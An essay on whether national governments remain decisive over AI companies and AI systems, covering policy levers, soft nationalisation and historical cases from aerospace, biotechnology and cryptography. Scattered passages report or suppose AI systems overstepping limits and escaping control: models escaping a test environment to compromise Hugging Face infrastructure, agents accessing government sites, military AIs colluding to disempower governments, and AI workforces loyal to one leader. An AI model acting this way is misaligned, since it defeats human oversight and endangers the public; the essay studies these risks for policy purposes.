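# Whether national governments stay decisive actors during and after a transition to transformative AI

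## What it would mean for governments to stay decisive

A few private companies build the most capable AI systems, and those systems may change economies and military power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who study the subject disagree about whether national governments will still settle the important outcomes during and after that change. The disagreement has practical consequences for someone deciding whether to spend the next several years in a ministry, a legislature or a regulator. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy in the US government*, the US federal government is likely to be the world's most consequential regulator of AI, but gaining influence inside it takes a long time. A person who needs five or ten years to become useful there is betting that governments will still matter by then.

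### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. This definition sets a much higher bar than talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually does. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

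The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most economically and militarily important work. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A lever is anything a government can use to change what AI companies or AI systems do.

Frontier AI companies are the few that train the most capable models. Lawmakers have found this category hard to define. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that this threshold looked obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system.

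### A test of decisiveness

Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets out both definitions. Combining them gives a workable test, under which an actor is decisive over an outcome if its choice changes that outcome even when other powerful actors oppose it.

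Consider a case where a powerful company wants an outcome to go one way. By this test, the government is decisive over that outcome if its choice would change the outcome while the company's preference stayed the same, and not decisive if the company would get its way whatever the government chose.

The clause about opposition matters in practice because a government that gets what it asks for from a willing company has shown very little about whether it is decisive. *The Grammar of Social Power* treats power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with some people's assistance and despite the resistance of others, so a government that needs the help of its courts and an allied chip exporter can still be decisive. Weber defines power as a probability, so decisiveness comes in degrees.

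The test still has two problems. Steven Lukes argued in his later work that power is a capacity its holder may never use. If a government has never stopped a company from training a model, its record can't show whether it was unable to or never wanted to. The test also takes the government's wishes as given. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes companies using their growing economic power to shape both policy and public opinion. A government whose wishes were shaped this way could pass the test even though the companies held the real influence.

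### Four outcomes

A government can be decisive for some outcomes and irrelevant to others. Four outcomes matter most: whether and when developers build transformative AI, how people deploy it, who receives the gains, and who commands force.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, writes that private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, while states keep their powers over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. Chesterman's main example of effective state power is US export controls on advanced chips, which Washington has used to limit who gets the compute for frontier systems, despite objections from those who wanted it. But the controls apply to foreign developers, so they are weak evidence of whether Washington could hold back an American company that wanted to continue. Rhodes (2026),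 in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that company leaders call the government the only body able to slow them, while the government leaves the pace to the market. As long as each side defers to the other, neither side's power is properly tested.

Government control over deployment is a clear example of power that depends on developers' consent. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government early access to a model before release, but they don't have to. The order also disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing regime, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider allowing up to 30 days for this access, and adds that the voluntary framework could become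 a foundation for stronger oversight. Under the order alone, the government does not meet the test for staying decisive, because a developer that refuses access can still release its model.

The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 comes closer to a test of power, because the two sides wanted different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the military not to use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars its products from some or all government work. At the time, the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal concludes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it is still unsettled whether firms or the state should govern AI.

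Who receives the gains depends on wages, profits, taxes and public spending, and governments differ in their power to tax. A state with the companies and data centres on its own territory can compel them to pay. A weaker state may not be able to, since, as Segal points out, technology firms could respond to a tax dispute by cutting off its access to data, compute or models.

Governments command nearly all organised force today, and they ultimately rely on it to collect taxes and enforce laws. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company might change that. The leading AI companies are currently within a few months of one another. If AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability, and the police and military might have to rely on the leading company's AI to defend against that same AI.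 The company could have trained the systems it sold them to obey its chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command. Or it could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra says all this depends on how quickly AI research by AI leads to better AI. If that feedback loop is slow, rivals stay close and no single company becomes indispensable.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

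"Will governments stay decisive?" can mean at least four things, and the answers need not agree.

Staying decisive can mean that governments remain more powerful than companies. *The AI power paradox*, an earlier essay, gives the best-known form of the worry that AI threatens the place of nation states as the world's main geopolitical actors, and that technology companies will gain the kind of power that only states used to have. Evidence on this question concerns law, money, chips and how much each side depends on the other.

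Staying decisive can also mean prevailing against AI systems that people no longer control. A government could command every company on its territory and still lose to such systems. In one of Cotra's scenarios, the AI systems that run the US and Chinese militaries have goals that conflict with their operators' goals, and they cooperate to disempower both governments. In a slower version, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further than most and treats some current AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It classifies them by what they do and makes no claim about consciousness. Such systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement. This is good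 evidence that AI systems shape outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they could prevail against a government determined to switch them off.

Whether governments stay decisive also depends on which governments are meant, since a few could keep control of AI while most do not. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance as of May 2025 and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a scenario in which the US government and a few partners use nationalisation and regulation to gain a monopoly over AI computing, algorithms and talent, while the economies of countries that fail to keep up suffer.

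Last, it can mean that governments are strong relative to citizens who might otherwise influence them. China shows how different this question can be from whether governments have power over companies. Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party commands the country's technology firms, setting long-term strategy and steering private effort towards state goals. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a private sector that must be subservient to the party, and a government intent on rapidly integrating AI into surveillance, among other things. Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out, and better surveillance makes it harder for them to organise against it.

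Democracies face a version of the same problem. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders of institutions could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Such a workforce would carry out orders that some of the officials and soldiers a ruler needs today might refuse.

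In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to act. The figures are gut estimates, some of them fed through a simple model, but the reasoning suggests that the same power that lets a government stop a company also makes the government the more likely source of the danger.

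### Routes to leverage

A government can influence the outcome in four main ways. It can regulate how models are released or used. It can control compute and energy by deciding who may buy chips, build data centres or connect them to the grid. It can take over AI projects outright, as in the "AGI Manhattan Project" that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has called inevitable. It can also do so through soft nationalisation, in which contracts, rules, security demands and ownership stakes gradually add up to control. Finally, it can redistribute the gains through taxes, public ownership or payments to citizens.

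These routes give governments influence over different outcomes. A government that only redistributes leaves companies to decide what to build and when. One that takes over a project can influence all four outcomes, but it then needs the state capacity to run it, meaning the ability to learn what is happening, decide, and carry out the decision. Winter and Bullock stress that this capacity grows slowly, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal authorities all take years.

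### AI in December 2026

As of the end of 2026, the transition has at most begun. People still do most of the economically and militarily important work, though in some fields AI does much more than assist them. By April, when Winter and Bullock wrote, engineers at some frontier AI companies had reported that current systems were writing a significant majority of the code for the next ones, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier in the year. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) discusses that episode alongside a pledge that company executives signed at the White House on September 29.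 The pledge, which the signatories called "morally binding", gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, and Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration for the most advanced systems would have applied to about five companies. AI depends far less on public money than nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet did. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, more than thirty times as much.

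However, the companies are not wholly separate from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign of the government's interest in AI for military use. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and reported near-unanimity that no one is steering. It described the frontier companies as having the most power and expertise while being unaccountable to governments. This finding concerns what governments have done so far, which, by Lukes's point about unused power, doesn't settle what they could do.

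### What the evidence can show

Arguments about AI and the state can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not whether they are true. Cotra's conclusion, for example, depends on a fast feedback loop. Historical cases show what governments managed to do with earlier strategic technologies when companies or scientists resisted, though governments had often funded those technologies themselves. The most direct evidence is what governments did in 2025 and 2026, but it covers a short period, and much of it consists of voluntary arrangements that never met serious opposition.

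Law defines what a government may compel, but not whether officials will use that power. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work), but its successor, as Chesterman recounts, declined to enforce the rule that contained them. Comparing countries helps separate what is true of governments in general from what is true only of the one with most of the chips. Economic models can project the state's income and bargaining position in a world where AI does most of the work, but the projections depend on the models' assumptions. Scenario exercises and forecasts record how informed people expect governments and companies to behave, but the most important ones can't yet be checked against what happens.

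This evidence all predates the transition. It is drawn or extrapolated from states that still depend on human workers for revenue and on human soldiers and officials to carry out orders.

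## Arguments that states will keep control of AI, and that they will be outpaced

The first argument that states will keep control is that they hold a monopoly on force. A government can send police into a company's offices, and the company cannot lawfully respond in kind. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how early nation states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, then kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. States also have a constitutional claim to this monopoly. Companies may normally choose their terms of sale, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* points out that citizens of a republic have given the state its power of violence, and that only the democratic process may decide how to use it.

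A government can use force only against people and things within its reach. The British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes in India, months by sea from the government that had chartered it. The leading American AI companies, by contrast, have their headquarters, most of their staff and much of their compute in the United States, whose government would want to control them. Leicht adds that the companies depend on volatile investment and the government's goodwill, while the government depends on them for its strategic edge and a rising stock market. He expects the companies to accept a great deal of control to stay competitive.

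Governments need a reason to act as well as the means. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel expects them to become much more active once serious security threats emerge, even if private money still pays for most of the research. He thinks they are especially unlikely to stay passive if AI safety failures cause increasing damage, or if one that threatens humanity's survival becomes clearly plausible. Private actors also can't pass binding safety rules or make treaties.

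Garfinkel was asking whether work on AI governance is worthwhile, and he claims only that governments will matter in most of the scenarios where such work turns out to be really useful. There could be other scenarios in which neither governments nor the work matters.

Garfinkel's argument also assumes that danger becomes visible while there is still time to respond. If officials ignored a serious incident, that would count against it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI informed the European Commission's AI Office and the public, while recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Leicht writes that US officials were already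 restricting access to frontier models, but that the White House refused to publish its framework for doing so. The US government was therefore acting, as Garfinkel predicted, though outsiders can't tell how well its restrictions address the danger.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2025 that even without an accident, states will want to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) once they see it as a route to power, as they did with nuclear weapons. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. It could invent new weapons, and if it could also rapidly improve itself, the first country to have it might be able to dictate terms to all the others. Herd expects national security officials to notice this before elected politicians do.

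Control could then start without any new law. Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company to explain that their superiors would like to follow its progress and that everyone hopes to keep the arrangement unofficial. He thinks export law is already broad enough that a company would be foolish to respond by going to court, though he says he is not a legal expert.

Herd leaves open whether governments would act in time. He thinks a government can control companies within its borders much more easily than it can stop software and techniques from spreading abroad. A company could escape government control only if AI progressed so fast that the company gained an advantage over the government before officials understood what it had. His argument would look weak if officials came to see AI as militarily decisive and still left its development to the market.

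### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed soft nationalisation in 2024 as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a Manhattan Project for AI. They expect the US government to add controls one after another as its security concerns grow, until regulation and nationalisation are hard to tell apart.

Cheng and Katzke give several reasons why full nationalisation would be a last resort. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their business. Nvidia, which supplied about 80 percent of the AI chip market, was worth $3 trillion. Taking over companies of this size would be enormously expensive and provoke legal and political resistance. Officials would also worry that a takeover would end the competition that had helped put the United States ahead. Most importantly, Cheng and Katzke think lighter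 measures would satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly every scenario.

They list thirteen sets of levers, most of which range from mild to severe. The last column gives a precedent or parallel they cite.

| Set of levers | Milder use | Stronger use | Precedent or parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key figures and incidents | Permanent officials inside the labs | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
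| Management | Government advisers to company leaders | Board seats, approval of executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging labs into a federal agency | Human Genome Project |
| Limits on development | Reports on large training runs | Licences or bans | Moratorium on gain-of-function research |
| Limits on customers | Disclosure of major customers | Government as sole distributor | Federal management of uranium |
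| Limits on use | Reports on use and misuse | Bans on particular uses | Prohibited practices in the EU AI Act |
| Limits on compute | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters | Export controls on chips |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers | Manhattan Project travel restrictions |
| Research and information | Classification of some research | Government ownership of intellectual property | Export controls on cryptography |
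| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory practices and outside audits | Rules for defence contractors |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in a federal agency's hands | Circuit-breakers on stock exchanges |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | Full acquisition | Conrail, 1976 |
| Profits and tax | A special tax on AI labs | Caps on investors' returns | None |

Critics replied that contracts and some kinds of oversight are ordinary government business, and Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label "soft nationalisation" doesn't suit every item. If every new rule counts as soft nationalisation, almost anything Washington does will confirm their prediction. A fairer test is the direction of change, so that the prediction fails if AI gains obvious military value while the government's control over the companies stays flat or shrinks.

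Leicht's account of 2026 suggests that government control has grown. Officials asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back products, and both complied, partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own models alarmed them. The voluntary early access in the June 2 executive order also matters, because once the National Security Agency (NSA) sees models before release, officials know that they could intervene, and they can delay a release by taking their time over the tests. But the companies never refused, so these events did not really test the government's power.

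### Companies ahead of the state

One argument that states will be outpaced is that AI companies understand the technology better than governments do. Segal observes that the frontier labs have the ability to build new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. Governments may therefore be unprepared for a breakthrough, or unaware of a flaw in systems that the country relies on. Companies could also set technical and safety standards that limit what later regulation can change. The argument assumes that governments can't hire, buy or compel the expertise they lack. It would be weaker if government testers regularly found dangers that developers had missed.

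Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, calls the emerging order "technopolar", meaning that a handful of technology companies shape it alongside states. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarises the 2021 version of the argument, that a few very large companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. On this argument, the internet could also end the system of sovereign territories dating from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

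Bremmer's 2025 restatement, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, leads with the war in Ukraine. SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept the country online after the Russian invasion. Ukraine later asked for coverage of Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval forces with a submarine drone, but Elon Musk refused, and even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. This nearly passes the test of decisiveness, since a company owner prevailed over a government's wishes. But Bremmer describes only a failure to persuade Musk. He doesn't say that Washington tried to compel SpaceX, and Ukraine had no ready substitute for Starlink.

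The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence that governments depend on AI companies. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which suggests that it had no quick replacement. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that several defence contractors had already begun moving to other AI providers. If a government can replace a disobedient supplier within months, it depends on the industry as a whole, and any one company has much less power over it. This would change if a single company pulled far ahead, as in Cotra's scenario.

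Bremmer also argues that AI moves too fast for regulation, so rules for today's models would be out of date by the time they took effect. In August 2026 he still thought that almost nobody was governing AI (Bremmer, 2026, *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*). Ferguson (2026) similarly concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that only money and physics constrain the race between companies and the race between superpowers. Ferguson's paper is dated June 2. Later that month, the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market with export controls, which required no new legislation. So the argument from speed seems right about detailed rules that take years to write, but it is weaker when a government can simply order a company to stop.

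Companies can also try to influence the government. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government, while keeping control of his companies. Bremmer thinks that some technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state now want to capture it, partly because AI and other frontier technologies can't scale without state support. This gives considerable support to the case for states, because capturing the government is only worth the money if the government still affects the outcome.

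As a result, Bremmer now sees a hybrid world in which technology companies have extraordinary power in the United States, companies serve the Communist Party in China, and everyone else is caught between the two countries. He worries less about whether the state can contain the companies than about whether open societies can survive the fusion of state and companies.

Others agree that states and AI companies are merging but disagree about which is absorbing the other. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, published by ECAEF, a free-market foundation, argues that states are capturing the companies whose technology has become critical, whereas the more familiar worry is that companies capture their regulators. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, a June 2026 column in the *Oman Observer*, allows for either nationalisation in all but name or a de facto corporate takeover of the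 government. To tell which is happening, one would have to look at disputes between governments and the companies close to them. If the companies regularly lose, the state is the stronger partner.

### AI systems outside the law

Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) that AI is developing into a form of power to which law can't apply at all. He thinks this is a deeper problem than the contest between governments and companies.

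Veitch says that courts can settle disputes over ordinary business conduct, such as whether a company can lawfully copy copyrighted text and images from the internet to train a model. But he thinks the distinction between legal and illegal no longer fits once the resulting system reasons and acts independently of its programmers. He compares regulating such a system to reading a criminal statute to a horse, because the system isn't a legal person and the threat of punishment doesn't affect it.

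Veitch calls this condition "a-legality" and expects it to spread as governments build AI into their own work. He points to AI agents that run on blockchains and can move money and computing resources on their own. The more independence these agents have, the less any state can regulate them. He thinks authoritarian governments are as exposed as democratic ones.

The comparison with horses is useful because the law holds their owners responsible. The same approach partly worked after the Hugging Face incident. The models had acted without instruction, but a company could still report to a regulator, and officials could inspect its systems. Veitch's argument therefore depends on there being no person or company that a government can hold responsible for what an AI system does. An agent that paid for its own computing, had no identifiable operator and survived a government's attempts to shut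 it down would be strong evidence for his argument.

His claim that existing law often shields powerful actors from accountability is easier to accept. He gives the example of the EU AI Act, which doesn't cover military, defence or national security uses. But legislators chose to leave that gap, so it is evidence that they didn't want to control these uses and little evidence about whether they could.

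### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will transform society as quickly as most of these writers assume. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads.

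Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI systems can become more capable without becoming more powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people can prevent even very capable systems from gaining too much of it. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. If they are right, governments would have decades to adapt and could stay decisive without drastic new powers.

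Slow adoption of AI doesn't delay every danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains that attackers can misuse a new AI capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The paper recommends building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by better defending hospitals and power grids. But it also says that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have weakened US state capacity, and that the federal government's work on resilience has been underwhelming. The extra time from slow adoption helps only if governments use it.

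In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on change. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but now say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". They also take recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had written.

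That result is some evidence that AI can't yet run open-ended research by itself. It doesn't rule out a large speed-up from AI that writes code and runs experiments for human researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the strongest challenge to the normal-technology view. It predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI agents producing good open-ended research without human help would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view, as would rapid adoption in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine or the military.

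### The power to stop and the power to steer

Some of this disagreement comes from the different meanings of "control". A government has legal power when the law allows it to give an order, and the power to enforce when the order changes what people do. An order can change what people do without making the world better.

A government's practical influence can exceed its legal power or fall short of it. During the Anthropic dispute, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, demanded that other companies stop doing business with Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that, according to many analysts, neither of the statutes behind the designation authorised such a broad demand. Contractors started changing suppliers anyway, even though Anthropic had announced that it would go to court. Influence could fall short with a model that anyone can download, since a lawful ban might have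 little effect on copies already in circulation.

A government can stop a product if it can identify the company and threaten it credibly. Steering AI is much harder, because officials have to understand what the models can do, choose between possible futures and keep the companies cooperating for years. Both sides could be right, since the arguments from force and territory mainly support the claim that states can stop AI products, while those from knowledge and speed mainly cast doubt on whether states can steer AI.

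Even governments' power to stop AI development may not last. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the core techniques of AI are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. They think restrictions can gain only a few months at most, unless governments also license models and limit what researchers may publish. A single advance that made training much cheaper could defeat all of these controls.

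Leicht thinks a lockdown could be stable because a government that controls the best AI can use it to watch for competing projects, monitor chips and extend its lead. Its stability depends on whether monitoring improves faster than dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

Governments may also choose not to stop AI development even where they could. Cheng and Katzke expect the United States not to slow its own companies unless China joins an agreement to do the same. They think the US government will use its growing control mostly to secure AI and direct it towards defence.

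Successful enforcement doesn't guarantee a good result either. After the Hugging Face incident, two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht fears that an underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency might someday do this work in secret, and he wants outside evaluators to become so good at testing models that the government has little reason to replace them. Herd sees a danger even in competent control. Fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances for someone to deploy a system recklessly, but a government takeover could also turn a commercial race into a race between states with a history of distrust and war.

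## Historical evidence from aerospace, biotechnology, cryptography and nuclear energy

The US government has often tried to control civilian technologies with military uses, sometimes against the wishes of companies and scientists. Leung's 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, uses three such technologies, aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, to predict the politics of AI. Leung expected the state to restrict AI companies more and more, although many people at the time thought they were too powerful to regulate.

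### Leung's model

Leung studies what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, can create vast wealth and substantially affect national security. Three actors compete over them. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's dangers. Companies want profit, and researchers want to do research and share it freely.

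The model divides a technology's life into three phases. In the first, the government pays for most of the basic research because private investors find it too uncertain. In the second, companies turn the research into products, private investors become the main source of funding, and the technology spreads abroad. In the third, a few large companies dominate the market and their conflicts with the government intensify, often after an accident or an attack has frightened the public.

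As a technology matures, the state loses its lead in money and technical skill, so it depends more on companies. But its legal power grows, because officials now have specific products and companies to regulate. Leung therefore expects the state to buy more from companies and to do more to stop them from selling abroad.

The model predicts that these conflicts will grow, but not who will win them. Leung also refined the model while studying the three cases, so their fit with it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

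### Aerospace

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government wanted military superiority in space and an American lead in satellite communications. It pursued these goals mainly through research money, military contracts and laws that favoured the industry, and companies mostly welcomed this. In 1959, the major telecommunications companies spent more on space research than NASA did, which doesn't fit the model's first phase. Private money was therefore important almost from the start, as it has been with recent AI.

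The main conflict was over China. American satellite makers wanted to launch on Chinese rockets, and for several years they got most of what they asked for. President Clinton imposed sanctions in 1993, granted exemptions after intense lobbying and lifted the sanctions in 1994. In 1996, responsibility for licensing commercial satellite exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which made it easier to work with Chinese companies.

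Then, in 1998, the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. The companies had shared with China their findings about why a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite had exploded, which might have helped China improve its missiles. Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department and classified satellites as munitions. The government did not prove its case against either company, but Loral paid $20 million and Hughes, by then owned by Boeing, paid $32 million to protect their chances of getting future licences.

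The government was decisive in this case, since it got its way against companies that had lobbied hard. Leung attributes much of the industry's compliance to its dependence on the government, which was a major customer from the beginning. AI companies depend on the government much less, because private investment in AI is far larger than their defence awards.

Export controls cost American companies some satellite sales. Telesat Canada, for example, started buying French satellites to avoid American licensing problems. Leung reports that the American share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999, but a law passed in late 1998 can't explain most of that. The American share of the satellite market later fell from 65 percent in 1997–1999 to 40 percent in 2001 and 2002, which fits the law's timing better, although demand for satellites was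 also weak by then. The US government could decide what American companies sold, but it couldn't keep China from becoming a space power, and China put a person into orbit in 2003.

### Biotechnology

Researchers had much more influence over biotechnology. In the early 1970s, they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried about accidents. Researchers agreed to a voluntary moratorium in 1974 and wrote safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. They hoped this would persuade Congress not to legislate. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the research in 1978, and none passed. Researchers had lobbied against them and withdrawn some of their own warnings as exaggerated. But the government also wanted to promote a new industry, so the bills' failure doesn't show that researchers could have defeated a determined state.

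The US government became more determined to control dangerous pathogens after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. Congress restricted who could possess certain pathogens and toxins, and required laboratories that handled them to register. The government largely succeeded, partly because it was regulating physical samples in identifiable buildings.

Governments found it harder to control information. In 2005, a federal advisory board recommended changes to a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, but the journal *Science* published the paper without them. The journal's editor replied that officials could not block a paper for being sensitive unless they classified it. In 2011, the same board advised against publishing two papers on mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. After an outcry from scientists, the board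 approved revised versions.

The government had more power over research that it funded. In 2014, it paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. But its rules for risky research didn't apply to institutions without federal money. In 2017, the company Tonix announced that it had paid to have horsepox, a close relative of the smallpox virus, synthesized. Grant conditions can't stop a company that pays for its own research, and private companies pay for most frontier AI research.

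In Leung's model, the state clashes increasingly with companies over the spread of technology, but her history of biotechnology contains little of this. After 2001, the government mainly wanted companies to develop vaccines and drugs against biological attack, and many were reluctant. Successful biotechnology companies earned an average return of about 32 percent in 2001, compared with 8.5 percent for major defence contractors. In response, the government spent $6 billion between 2004 and 2013 to get the vaccines and drugs made, and tried contracts that suited companies better.

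Courts could change the biotechnology industry's property rights without its consent. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA can't be patented merely because someone has isolated it. The patent office had issued 2,645 patents for isolated DNA over the previous three decades, and many of them faced legal challenges after the ruling.

### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, is the best example of the US government making concessions. The government wanted to read foreign adversaries' messages and keep the police able to tap phones. It also wanted American banks and companies to have secure communications, which made the first two goals harder to achieve.

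Until the 1970s, the NSA dominated advanced research in cryptography. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. In 1977, an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the organisers of an academic conference that presenting such work to foreigners could break arms export law. Hellman spoke anyway. In 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for cryptography patents, then withdrew them after protests. The NSA eventually settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

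The government had more success controlling products. It classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1992, it agreed to quickly approve exports of some software with keys of up to 40 bits. Someone with enough computers could try all of the roughly one trillion possible 40-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 300 trillion trillion times as many 128-bit keys, too many for anyone to try.

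Software companies often found it simplest to sell a weak version abroad and a strong one at home. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days, mostly using idle computers. By then, companies wanted to sell goods over the internet and needed customers everywhere to trust their encryption.

Free software was even harder to contain, because the government could not recall copies once they had spread. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

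The Clinton administration also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993, it proposed the Clipper chip for voluntary use. The chip would encrypt phone calls, while two federal agencies each held part of the key that investigators needed to decode them. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy phones whose calls the US government could decode. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could get the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. Few people outside the government bought the phones.

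The administration then retreated in stages. In 1996, it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. It allowed exports of 56-bit products if companies promised to add a way to recover keys. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

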